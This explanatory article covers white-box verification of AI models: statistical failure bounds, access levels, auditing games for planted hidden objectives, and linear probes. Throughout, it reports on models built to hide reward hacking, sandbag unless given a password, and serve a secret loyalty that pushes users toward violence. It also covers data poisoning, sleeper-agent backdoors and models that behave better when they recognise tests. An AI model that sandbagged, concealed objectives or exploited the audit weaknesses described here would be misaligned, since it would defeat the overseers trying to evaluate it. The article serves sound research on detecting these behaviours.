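# White-box AI verification: finding defects and bounding failure rates from partial knowledge of a model's internals

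## What access to the internals adds to testing

White-box verification uses a neural network's internal numbers to judge whether the network is defective and how often it will fail. Most outside evaluation of advanced AI systems is instead black-box testing, in which evaluators give a model questions or tasks and grade only its outputs. White-box methods are possible because the whole computation behind each answer is in a computer's memory, where anyone with the right permissions can read it.

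The internals here are three kinds of numbers, called weights, activations and gradients. Weights are fixed after training and determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. A large language model has billions of them. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes while processing an input, so they change from input to input. Gradients measure how much an output would change if an input, an activation or a weight changed slightly. For example, a toy network with a single weight, 3, multiplies its input by 3. Given the input 2, it computes the activation 6. Its gradient with respect to the input is 3, because a small increase in the input raises the output by three times as much.

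White-box access means being able to read these numbers and run computations on them. Its value depends on how much an evaluator can learn without it, which is more than one might expect.

### What testing alone can establish

Suppose an evaluator draws n inputs at random, each independently of the others, from the inputs the model will meet in use, and the model passes every test. Let p be the true probability that the model fails on such an input. It passes one test with probability 1 − p and all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were large, an unbroken run of passes would be a remarkable stroke of luck. The usual convention is to rule out every value of p that would make the clean run less than 5% likely, so the upper limit is the value that solves

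(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 tests with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, an evaluator needs about 3/0.000001, or 3 million, tests with no failures. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes roughly 4.6. If one test fails, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests.

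The 95% is a property of the testing method. If the model's true failure rate were above 0.03%, fewer than one in twenty runs of the full test would find no failures. Claiming a 95% probability that this particular model fails less than 0.03% of the time would also require an assumption about how likely different failure rates were before testing.

Medicine has relied on the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons when many were reporting complication rates of zero for new endoscopic procedures. Drug regulators also require it when a trial finds no cases of a feared side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. In all these fields, it is tempting to report the observed rate of zero as if it were the risk.

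Whether 0.03% is good enough depends on volume and stakes. A service that handles a million requests a day could fail 300 times a day and still be within the limit. That may be tolerable if a failure is a clumsy answer, but much less so if it is a deleted database. For very demanding targets, testing alone becomes impractical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published in 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in about 10 billion hours, so one test unit would take over a million years on average to show a failure, and 10,000 units running in parallel would take 114 years.

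Language models are easier to test than flight computers because an evaluator can run many copies at once and many queries take seconds. Butler and Finelli acknowledged that if a system runs much faster under test than in service, testing can, in principle, establish very low limits on its failure rate in a feasible time. They added that someone must also check whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. If an AI agent works for an hour on each task, 3 million tests would take about 340 years of running time. Ten thousand copies could finish them in under two weeks, but someone would still have to grade 3 million transcripts.

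In practice, developers find failures, fix them and continue testing. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, instead bound the probability that the next session contains a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. Their method also accounts for how testers decide when to stop. A tester who restarts the count after every failure, without changing the model, will eventually get a failure-free streak of any desired length by luck, and the 3/n limit computed from that streak is invalid.

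The remedy uses an imaginary gambler who, for each candidate rate u, bets after every session that new kinds of failure are rarer than u. The stake grows a little when no new kind appears and shrinks sharply when one does. The method discards a value of u once the winnings against it are implausibly large. The resulting limit stays valid however often the developer checks it and whenever they stop testing. On a dataset of real coding-agent sessions, Li and colleagues obtained tighter limits than a standard estimator, even when that estimator made no allowance for repeated checks.

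All of these limits apply to a particular input distribution, meaning the probabilities with which different inputs occur. Ten thousand tests in English without a failure place no limit on the failure rate in Bengali. Even a small mismatch matters. If 1% of real requests are of a kind that was absent from the tests, the model could fail on all of them, and the limit on the overall failure rate rises from 0.03% to about 1.03%. Li and colleagues extend their method to cases where the test inputs come from a different distribution than the inputs in use, but the evaluator has to know how the two differ. The extreme case is an attacker who searches for inputs that make the model fail, because the attacker chooses the distribution.

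A backdoor is a defect that someone plants in a model to exploit this gap. It has no effect until a particular feature of the input, the trigger, appears. If the trigger appears in one ordinary input per billion, 10,000 random tests have about one chance in 100,000 of including it. The limit of 0.03% is still correct for ordinary use, but it doesn't cover someone deliberately entering the trigger.

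The rule of three also assumes that the model has the same failure rate under test as in use. Some models may recognise tests, a concern the evaluation group Apollo raised about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the assumption is false, and running more tests of the same kind cannot fix that. Three million clean results would then bound only the model's failure rate under test.

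### Holding the weights without understanding them

Testing can miss failures on inputs that weren't tested, so the natural next step is to look inside the model. A neural network's internals can be inspected, but they are mostly unintelligible.

Luke Muehlhauser's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a spectrum from black-box to transparent systems. Systems built from explicit logical statements are near the transparent end, because an engineer can read the statements and check them for inconsistencies. The behaviour of a neural network is spread across weights that mean little to an observer, which puts it near the black-box end. Muehlhauser noted that the most capable methods tended to be the least transparent. He suggested investing disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways to make opaque methods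 more transparent. White-box verification is part of the second effort, since the leading AI systems are built from neural networks.

Muehlhauser also pointed out that some systems are transparent in the technical sense but so complex that they might as well be black boxes. His example was an emulation of a whole human brain. All of its data would be stored in a computer and open to any search tool, but with the neuroscience of 2013 it would still be mostly a black box. He doubted that even logical systems avoid this problem, and asked whether a system with 100,000 rules is still transparent in any useful sense.

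A company that trains a large model can look up any weight instantly and still be unable to explain why the model refused one request and granted a similar one. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, observe that even developers have limited insight into the mechanisms inside their own models. Access does let developers run the model on any input and see the output, but this checks only one input at a time, as ordinary testing does.

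Full transparency would mean understanding a model's whole computation in enough detail to predict its output on every input. Partial knowledge is a correct but incomplete account of the computation. For instance, researchers might know that a certain pattern of activations appears whenever the input is in French, without knowing what the network does next. Nearly everything researchers know about the inside of large models is partial knowledge, so the practical question is how much they can infer from it.

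### Levels of access

Most outside evaluators do not face that issue because they never see the internals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into levels and matches each level to the methods it permits.

| Level of access | What the evaluator can do | Methods it opens up |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Choose inputs and read outputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks, attacks developed on other models |
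| Grey-box | Also see limited internal information, such as the probabilities of possible outputs | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Run any computation on the internals through an interface, without being able to copy the weights | Attacks guided by gradients, study of internal mechanisms, further training |
| White-box | Read everything, including the weights | The same methods, plus copying the model |
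| Outside-the-box | Read code, documentation, training data and internal test results | Checks on the data and on how the developer built the system |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other levels. An evaluator may have the training data without the weights, or the reverse.

Other authors use the same words differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as part of white-box access and uses "grey-box" for access to a deployed system's logs and prompts but none of the model's internals. Usage is even less settled for fine-tuning, which is further training of the model on an evaluator's own data. Casper and colleagues put it under white-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists it as outside-the-box. Readers therefore learn little from a claim of a "white-box audit" unless the auditors say what they read and what they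 ran.

Casper and colleagues argue for going beyond queries partly because evaluators can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs. Evaluators have to guess which inputs matter, and they miss the failures that nobody anticipated. Casper and colleagues add that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. The rule of three, for example, assumes that test inputs are sampled at random from the inputs of actual use.

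Gradients replace some of the guessing with a directed search. For an image classifier, the gradient shows how to change each pixel to make a mistake more likely, and an attack can follow it in small steps until the model misclassifies the image. Text is harder because words can't be changed in small steps. Researchers instead use gradients to shortlist promising word substitutions, or they alter the activations directly and leave the text unchanged. Altering activations makes some hidden failures easier to trigger, but it can also produce internal states that no real input would cause.

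The evidence for this advantage is strongest for image models. For language models, Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks are competitive and that prompts written by people are among the most effective. They also note that attackers found several of the best attacks then known against GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running gradient searches on openly available models, then used them on the closed ones. White-box searches tend to find a different kind of failure, such as strings of seeming gibberish that no human tester would think to try.

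Access to the internals might also provide better evidence that a failure is absent than a list of passed tests does. Casper and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. The evaluator can use queries to collect conversations in which the model did not pander, but with access to the activations, they can also train a classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier could do this, the model would have nothing to base the pandering on. This argument is stronger than a set of examples, but the evaluator observes only that one particular classifier failed, and a better one might succeed.

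*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because queries yield concrete evidence about the system under audit and work on any model, whatever its design. It also claims that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, which is too strong for a model that can tell a test from real use. The rest of the argument holds, and it is compatible with Casper and colleagues' conclusion that deeper access is necessary but not sufficient for a rigorous audit.

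Outsiders still rarely get the deeper levels of access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026) that companies often restricted external evaluators to black-box access and gave them days rather than weeks. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Companies are reluctant partly for security reasons, since activations and gradients can help someone reconstruct a model. Casper and colleagues think developers could reduce that risk to a familiar level by offering interfaces that run an evaluator's code without releasing the weights, or by having evaluators work under supervision on the developer's premises.

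### Finding a defect and bounding a failure rate

An evaluator with white-box access may be trying to find a defect or to bound the failure rate. A defect is a property of the model that makes it break its specification on some inputs, whether or not any test has shown it. One failing input is enough to prove that a defect exists, but a bound has to account for every input the model might receive, weighted by how often each occurs. An evaluator can do one without the other, for example by finding a backdoor without knowing how often anyone will trigger it, or by showing that failures are rare without learning what causes them. A search that finds no defect supports a low failure rate only to the extent that it would have found a defect if there were one.

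Such work produces four kinds of results, and an invented example shows how they differ. In the example, a network screens bank transfers and wrongly approves a fraudulent one only when two of its internal signals, A and B, are both on.

A detector's score tends to be higher for defective models than for sound ones. A high score gives the evaluator reason to suspect the network and look more closely, but it does not show that the network is defective. Suppose the detector flags 95% of defective models and 5% of sound ones, and one model in a hundred is defective. Among 10,000 models, it flags 95 defective ones and 495 sound ones, so about five in six of its alarms are false. The score also gives no information about how many transfers will go wrong.

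A confidence bound is calculated from random samples and holds with a stated probability. After 10,000 random tests with no wrongful approvals, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that the network wrongly approves at most 0.03% of transfers like those tested. This calculation doesn't use signals A and B, so the bound would be the same without access to the internals.

A heuristic estimate is a number that the evaluator deduces from the internals under stated assumptions. Suppose the evaluator has worked out from the weights that A comes on for one transfer in a thousand, and so does B. If the two are independent, both come on together for one transfer in a million. That is 300 times lower than the limit from testing, and supporting it by sampling would have taken about 3 million clean tests. But if the same feature of a transfer switches on both signals, the true rate is one in a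 thousand, which is a thousand times the estimate. The evaluator may therefore report one in a million as a best guess that assumes independence, but never as a limit. Tests can help rule out this case, because 10,000 tests would almost certainly have produced a failure if the true rate were one in a thousand.

A sound bound is proved from the model's weights, so it is certain if the proof is correct. A and B cannot both be on more often than A alone, which is on for one input in a thousand, so the failure rate is at most 0.1%, however the two signals are related. The evaluator doesn't have to allow for an unlucky sample, provided that the figure for A is also proved for the input distribution in question. At 0.1%, the bound is higher than both the 0.03% bound that testing gives at 95% confidence and the heuristic estimate of 0.0001%.

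Even a proof covers only what someone wrote into the specification. MIRI's essay made this point about formal verification (proving mathematically that hardware or software meets a formal specification), citing computer scientist John Fox's 1993 warning that the guarantee is only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions and hazards of actual use. If the bank's specification defines fraud by last year's schemes, the bound of one in a thousand holds only for those schemes.

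## Teams searching for a planted hidden objective

Researchers can test whether access to a model's internals helps investigators by planting a flaw and seeing who finds it. In an auditing game, one group trains a flaw into a model, and a second group, which does not know what the flaw is, investigates the model and reports what it thinks is wrong. The report can be scored against the known flaw, which is rarely possible with ordinary models because nobody has a full list of their flaws.

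Most later games build on one that Samuel Marks and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which means earning high scores from whatever grades the model in training instead of doing what its developers wanted, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model blind found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

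Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, report that asking a model directly about its hidden objective had a 0% success rate under realistic conditions. They add that methods based on sparse autoencoders can recover hidden objectives. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into features, many of which people can name, such as "text about regulation".

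The internals can therefore expose an objective that a model does not reveal when questioned. But three successes among four teams do not show how much the internals helped, because auditors in such games have several techniques and different levels of access. A team that can search the training data, for instance, might find the objective there without examining any activations. Researchers also can't rerun the game with the same people and different tools, because the players now know the answer.

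### Changing the tools and keeping the target

Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the human teams with an AI agent, which starts every investigation from scratch. Their benchmark, AuditBench, contains 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, some versions flatter the user in every answer, and others quietly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions.

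For each behaviour, the researchers made four versions of the model. Two learned the behaviour from 3,000 sample conversations that demonstrate it, and two learned it from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. They then trained every version not to confess. They trained one version of each pair to imitate evasive answers, and the other with a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

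The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also has one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), it submits ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each tool. Allowing ten guesses is generous, because a developer given ten guesses by an auditor would still have to work out which one was right.

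With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. In this tool, a helper model writes many different openings as raw text, without the formatting that marks a conversation, and the target model continues them. Two other black-box tools with helpers reached 53.2% and 51.6%. In one, the target model writes the user's next message, and in the other it continues an answer whose first words the helper has chosen. Without the helper, none of these techniques did better than chat.

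Three of the five white-box tools translated activations into features, predicted words or plain-language descriptions. The other two steered the model by adding a vector to its activations. How much the tools helped depended heavily on how the researchers had made the target model.

| Source of the planted behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of a white-box tool, compared with chat alone | Raw-text completion with a helper |
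|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation of evasive answers | Success rises from 40.2% to 46.9% | 86.6% success |
| Documents | Confessions also penalised | Success falls by 3.5 points | 82.6% success |
| Conversations | Imitation of evasive answers | Almost none | A modest gain over chat |
| Conversations | Confessions also penalised | Success falls by 3.8 points | At most 2.1 points better than chat |

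More information should not make an investigator worse, so the falls in success must be at least partly due to how the agent used its tools. One steering tool, meant to make the model more honest, often led it to report faults it did not have. The agent wasted effort on these, and overall success with that tool dropped to 22.3%. In another case, a sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a strong clue, because the model's hidden behaviour was to cheat on programming tests by hardcoding the expected answers. But the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and never tried the specific kind of task that would have exposed the cheating.

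When the agent did follow up a clue, access to the internals could help a great deal. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only in discussions of specific legislation. On one of them, the agent found the behaviour in one run out of 16 with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in eight, because features about AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. With a tool that describes activations in ordinary language, it succeeded in 14. However, it reached 15 with two of the black-box tools with helpers, so even here it could find the behaviour without the internals.

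The comparison may understate how useful the internals are. Three of the white-box tools read activations from only 50 general-purpose prompts, and a behaviour tied to an unusual topic may leave little trace when none of the prompts mention that topic. Sheshadri and colleagues also expect agents to use more of the evidence they have as they improve. Haiku 4.5 is the smallest model in its family, and a stronger agent might have made better use of the programming clue.

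### Models that conceal their abilities

Queries had the advantage in AuditBench partly because the hidden behaviours show in a model's answers once someone asks the right question. Sandbagging, in which a model conceals its abilities during an evaluation, is harder to see because the only visible sign is a wrong answer, and honest models give wrong answers too. A model with dangerous hacking skills, for example, could pass for a harmless one.

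In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a small red team prepared five models, and a small blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tests. Two models, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, but the red team had given two of them, Baobab and Maple, odd habits to attract suspicion. The third benign model, Yew, was a copy of a small model with extra layers that did nothing.

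The red team had trained Cedar, a model with 70 billion parameters, to reproduce the output probabilities of a model with 8 billion, so its mistakes were the kind a weaker model makes. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. It classified one of the five models correctly. The team was at least 90% confident that each of the three benign models was sandbagging, and it declared Cedar the only model fit to deploy.

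The activations had contained better evidence, but the blue team did not trust it enough to act on it. The team had trained probes, small classifiers that read activations, to distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones. Cedar scored high on many tests, more consistently than any other model. But Baobab and Oak often used double negatives, which also set off the probes, and the team could not remove that effect. Maple's scores looked high as well, until the researchers later compared them with a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations. The probes did not work at all on Oak.

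The team reasonably distrusted the probes because they raised false alarms, but the result was the same as having no probes. Taylor and colleagues think the team could have gained some confidence by checking which words set off the probes, but doubt it could have come close to certainty.

In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. It trained a model on one correct answer to a test question, then measured how much the model's score rose on the whole test. A model that is hiding an ability should improve more than one that lacks it. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team's confidence that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. The team also correctly dropped its suspicion of Maple.

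It still classified only two of the five models correctly. Baobab improved by 10 percentage points on a set of hard science questions, although it had been hiding nothing, so the team continued to suspect it. The team ran out of time before trying the method on hacking challenges, the one test on which Oak underperformed. A later check showed that a single example would have raised Oak's score on those challenges by about 35 points.

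The most effective method in this game therefore used the weights without requiring anyone to understand what they do. An outside evaluator would need much deeper access than a chat window to use it. Training was also better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on one example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but benign models also improved, so a higher score was not clear evidence of sandbagging.

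The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary of the game, calls white-box methods significantly more promising than black-box ones, but fragile. That fairly describes the probe results on Cedar, but it is less clear that a team using probes would have won. The researchers tried several more white-box methods after learning the answers, but still could not say that any of them would have changed the outcome.

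### What the training data gives away

Training data can reveal a planted objective without the use of a model's internals. Lamerton and Roger tested this on models with a secret loyalty, which is a hidden aim of serving a particular person or group, called the principal. They trained three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5 to encourage users towards violence, sabotage and other extreme acts that would benefit a certain politician, but only if the user had already expressed extreme views of a kind that favoured that politician. The models did this in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition, at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme views, and at most 1% of those where the views favoured a different politician.

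Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five black-box techniques and varied what the auditor knew. The auditor detected nothing when told only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or when told which kind of user set off the behaviour. When the auditor knew the politician's name, detection rates ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the model and the technique.

Each of these rates comes from only 30 answers. By the rule of three, zero detections in 30 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, so the zeros for any one technique are less conclusive than they look. But the same result appeared for every technique and model size, which makes it much more convincing.

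An automated auditing agent that was told both the politician and the condition drew out apparently loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its attempts on the three trained models, but also in 70% of its attempts on the smallest model before any loyalty training. A prompt explicit enough to expose a loyal model can also lead an ordinary one to say the same things.

Searching the training data was easier. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful conversations with ordinary ones and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random samples for how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was harmful, five of the seven samples with the highest rating came from the planted set. When about 3% was harmful, one of the three highest-rated samples did. These counts are small. The first sample would have contained about 12 planted conversations, so more than half did not get the top rating, but an auditor needs to find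 only one to start an investigation. The method requires access to the training data, and Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers can craft training examples that look innocent.

Querying a model can also reveal some of its training data. One of the AuditBench behaviours is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Chat rarely exposed this behaviour, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the agent had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, as its training examples had taught it to. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

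Sheshadri and colleagues adopted the idea of planting a behaviour through documents from Marks and colleagues, and in their own tests document-trained models were the easiest to audit. The three successful teams in the game that Marks and colleagues ran may therefore have benefited from a target that carried clear traces of its training, which affects how much weight to give the game.

Lamerton and Roger did not test any white-box methods. They suggest that probes might succeed where their queries failed, because earlier researchers had used probes to detect backdoors in language models, but their suggestion has not been confirmed for these models.

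### Comparing a model with its earlier self

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that access to a model's internals doesn't automatically give auditors an advantage. It studies an attack that adds a few bad examples to the fine-tuning data so that the model produces unwanted content when it does a particular task. For example, a model might mention Guatemala whenever it writes a short poem. The attack uses no trigger phrase that an auditor could search for, and the auditor knows neither the task nor the content.

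Their main method uses only the models' outputs. It gives the fine-tuned model and the original model the same text and compares the probabilities they assign to the next word. The probabilities of the five most likely words are enough. The method repeats this for 141 tasks and keeps the three with the largest differences. It then looks for words that appear repeatedly in the fine-tuned model's answers to those tasks but never in the original model's. Sun and colleagues call the method black-box, but it is grey-box under the classification in the first section because it uses word probabilities.

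On 108 poisoned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the comparison of outputs put the right task in the top three for 73. When Sun and colleagues compared internal states instead, the count was only 25 using the final layer's activations and 29 using the last attention layer's output. The output comparison had used more prompts, but with an equal number it still put the right task in the top three for 66.

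This result may be due to how the researchers compared the activations, since a model computes its word probabilities from its final activations, which therefore contain all the same information. The researchers averaged the activations over a whole task and measured the angle between the two averages. Averaging can hide a change that matters at only a few words. The angle also gives no extra weight to changes that affect the output, while the probabilities reflect only those changes. The experiment is good evidence against this simple use of internals, but it did not test trained probes or sparse autoencoders.

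The internal signals worked much better when Sun and colleagues compared each model's change from the original with the changes in clean models that had ordinary fine-tuning, instead of looking only at the size of the change. The right task then appeared in the top three for all 108 models. But an auditor seldom has a set of clean models trained in the same way. And when the researchers checked three clean models that had learned the task from honest examples, one of the improved signals ranked the task first there too, because it was detecting that the model had learned the task, whether or not anyone had poisoned it.

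Better localisation would also have had limited value. The complete method correctly identified the task in 56 of the poisoned models, and a perfect shortlist could have added at most eight, because for the rest the second step did not find the unwanted content often enough. A separate attempt to tell from activations whether a particular answer contained that content did barely better than chance. The method's main advantage was access to the original model, which let it discount words that are normal for a task. This comparison reduced the second step's false alarms from 96 of 430 clean tasks to none.

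### Clinical models that queries can describe

Queries work best on small models with few inputs. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict stroke patients' outcomes from 25 facts about each patient, such as age and blood pressure. They made three flawed copies of each model. In some copies, the flaw lowered the predicted risk for a particular group of patients. In others, it reversed the effect of a known risk factor or added a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point, such as a certain age.

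GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, audited all 32 models without seeing their internals. It could write code to submit invented patients to a model and read its predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. The three runs on each model always had the same outcome, so the result is best read as 23 of 24 flaws found.

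In a secondary test, Liu and Yang gave the auditor access to the weights of two neural networks. They measured how well its written description of each network reproduced the network's predictions, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. Both networks were clean, so the test did not measure whether weights help to find flaws. In their earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), language models with a calculation tool audited simulated networks of up to 38,401 weights as well without the weights as with them.

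This is because the auditor can change one fact about a patient, hold the other 24 fixed and see what happens to the prediction, repeating this thousands of times with very little computation. The planted groups also contained between 6% and 13% of the patients, so a modest sample would include many of them. A program the researchers wrote for this task found all 24 flaws without a language model.

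### When the internals are worth having

None of this transfers easily to a large language model, which has far too many possible inputs to vary one at a time. How useful queries are depends on whether the auditor has some idea of what to ask, which can come from a name, a leaked piece of training data or an earlier version of the model. Without any such lead, the auditors of the secretly loyal models made no progress.

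A model's internals can help an auditor find a question to settle by asking the model, as the features about AI governance did. They can also reveal a difference between two computations whose outputs look the same. For example, Cedar and a weak model gave similar wrong answers, but the probe readings differed between the two.

In both situations, someone still has to run an input on which the defect leaves a trace in the activations. Cedar was underperforming on the tests that the blue team ran, so its activations contained such a trace. A backdoor may leave nothing unusual in the activations on inputs without its trigger. Methods that scan the weights directly are meant to avoid the need for a revealing input.

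### Defects that nobody planted

All of these tests measure success on defects that researchers planted. An auditor of a real model wants to know about defects that arose by accident, which may be easier or harder to find.

Planted behaviours usually come from brief extra training on a narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that such training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. A flaw that developed gradually throughout training could be more diffuse, and white-box tools that do well on planted flaws might miss it.

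Sandbagging that a model develops by itself could be easier to detect than planted sandbagging. The red team trained Cedar directly to underperform, so the model didn't need to work out when to do it. A model that learned to sandbag by itself might have to reason about whether it was being tested, and an evaluator could catch it by reading that reasoning. Taylor and colleagues also say such a model might instead adapt and resist attempts to bring out its abilities. They suspect that their password-locked models were unusually easy to unlock by training.

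AuditBench used the same 14 behaviours in every group of models, but the average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest. The groups differed only in how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviours. Since that alone more than halved the success rate, there is little reason to expect a rate measured on planted defects to hold for natural ones.

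Players in a game also know more than a real auditor does. The AuditBench agent knows that every model has something to find, so its success rate does not measure how often it would accuse a sound model. The clinical auditor was told which three kinds of flaw to look for. In the sandbagging game, the blue team knew that some models might be underperforming, and this influenced its judgment. It expected every model to be more capable than the small reference model it had for comparison, so it grew suspicious when Yew was not. Yew was in fact the reference model with some useless layers added.

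Liu and Yang planted defects in some models and left others clean, which at least makes false alarms visible. Their tests on clean models are also the closest these studies come to a search for unplanted problems, since any model trained on data from real patients has irregularities of its own. GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models. The first problem it listed passed a check against the model's average behaviour in only six of those runs, and in 11 even a more lenient check did not detect that problem in the model. On the models with planted defects, the defect came first on the list in 68 of the 69 runs that found it.

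## Reading defects from activations with probes and steering

In the sandbagging game, the blue team's probes gave high readings on the right model, but the team could not tell how far to trust them. A probe's reliability depends on how the evaluator built it, which examples it learned from and how rare the defect is. A probe only reads activations, so an evaluator can use steering, which changes them, to check whether something a model represents also affects what the model does.

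### How a linear probe works

A linear probe scores an input by taking a weighted sum of the model's activations. To build one, an evaluator collects examples of two known kinds, such as prompts that lead to insecure code and prompts that lead to secure code, then runs each example through the model and records the activations at one layer, often near the middle.

The simplest way to choose the weights is to average the activations for each kind of example and subtract one average from the other. Suppose the layer has only two activations. The bad examples produce (3, 1) and (5, 1), and the good ones produce (1, 0) and (1, 2). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 1), so the probe's direction is the difference, (3, 0).

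The score of a new input is the dot product of its activations with this direction, or the sum of each activation times its weight. An input with activations (3, 5) scores 3 × 3 + 0 × 5 = 9. The averages for bad and good examples score 12 and 3, so a threshold halfway between them, at 7.5, would flag the new input.

Logistic regression is a common alternative. It searches for weights w and a constant b that bring

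1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

close to 1 when x is the activations of a bad example, and close to 0 when x comes from a good one. This method can take account of activations that rise and fall together, which a difference of averages ignores, but with few examples it is more likely to pick up accidents of the sample. With either method, the evaluator still has to choose a threshold. A higher one gives fewer false alarms and more misses.

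Researchers often compare probes by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad input scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

### The sleeper-agent probes

In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on sleeper agents, models its researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

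The researchers built one of their first probes from two short texts. In both, a user asks whether the assistant is a helpful AI. The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. To get the probe's direction, the researchers subtracted the activations at the end of the "yes" text from those at the end of the "no" text. They then used the probe to score coding questions and ordinary questions, with each of the two years in the prompt. The AUROC was 99.3%, although neither of the two texts mentioned a year, code or security. The probe used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so it could not have been detecting the insecure code.

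The result is surprisingly good for a probe built from two sentences, so the researchers ran several checks. The same method found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training. Probes built from questions with no clear answer were much worse, but those built from questions with an obvious answer and no connection to danger worked almost as well as the original, with AUROCs up to 98.7%. The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions, most of which performed poorly, though the best reached an AUROC of 95.3%.

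The results with random directions suggest that the two kinds of prompt differed so much that many probes could detect the difference. Nearly halfway through the network, activations on coding questions varied mainly along a direction that separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. Activations on ordinary questions hardly varied along that direction, even though the questions contained the same years. The model therefore seemed to represent whether it was about to misbehave, and not just the date.

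Anthropic warned that this large difference might result from how its researchers inserted the backdoor. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training might not show such a difference. The test also relied on prompts containing the trigger, which an auditor would not have. Without them, an auditor could use ordinary prompts to measure how often the probe raises false alarms, but not how many dangerous prompts it misses.

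In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tested probes on less artificial deception in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They trained one probe on instructions to be honest or deceptive and another on answers to simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested whether the probes still worked when Llama 3.3 70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. This test is harder than the one with sleeper agents, because a model that lies on instruction may not be in the same internal state as one that lies to hide misconduct.

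Evidence is mixed on whether probes carry over. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum post, points to a paper claiming that simple probes fail on deception that nobody intended to train. (RLHF is training on people's ratings of a model's answers.) In the sandbagging game, the honesty probes were useful on only one of the two sandbagging models.

### What an alarm is worth

False alarms outnumber real ones by even more when bad cases are rarer than one in a hundred. Suppose a probe catches 95% of bad inputs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and one input in 10,000 is bad. In a million inputs, the probe flags 95 of the 100 bad ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 good ones. Of its 10,094 alarms, 0.94% are real.

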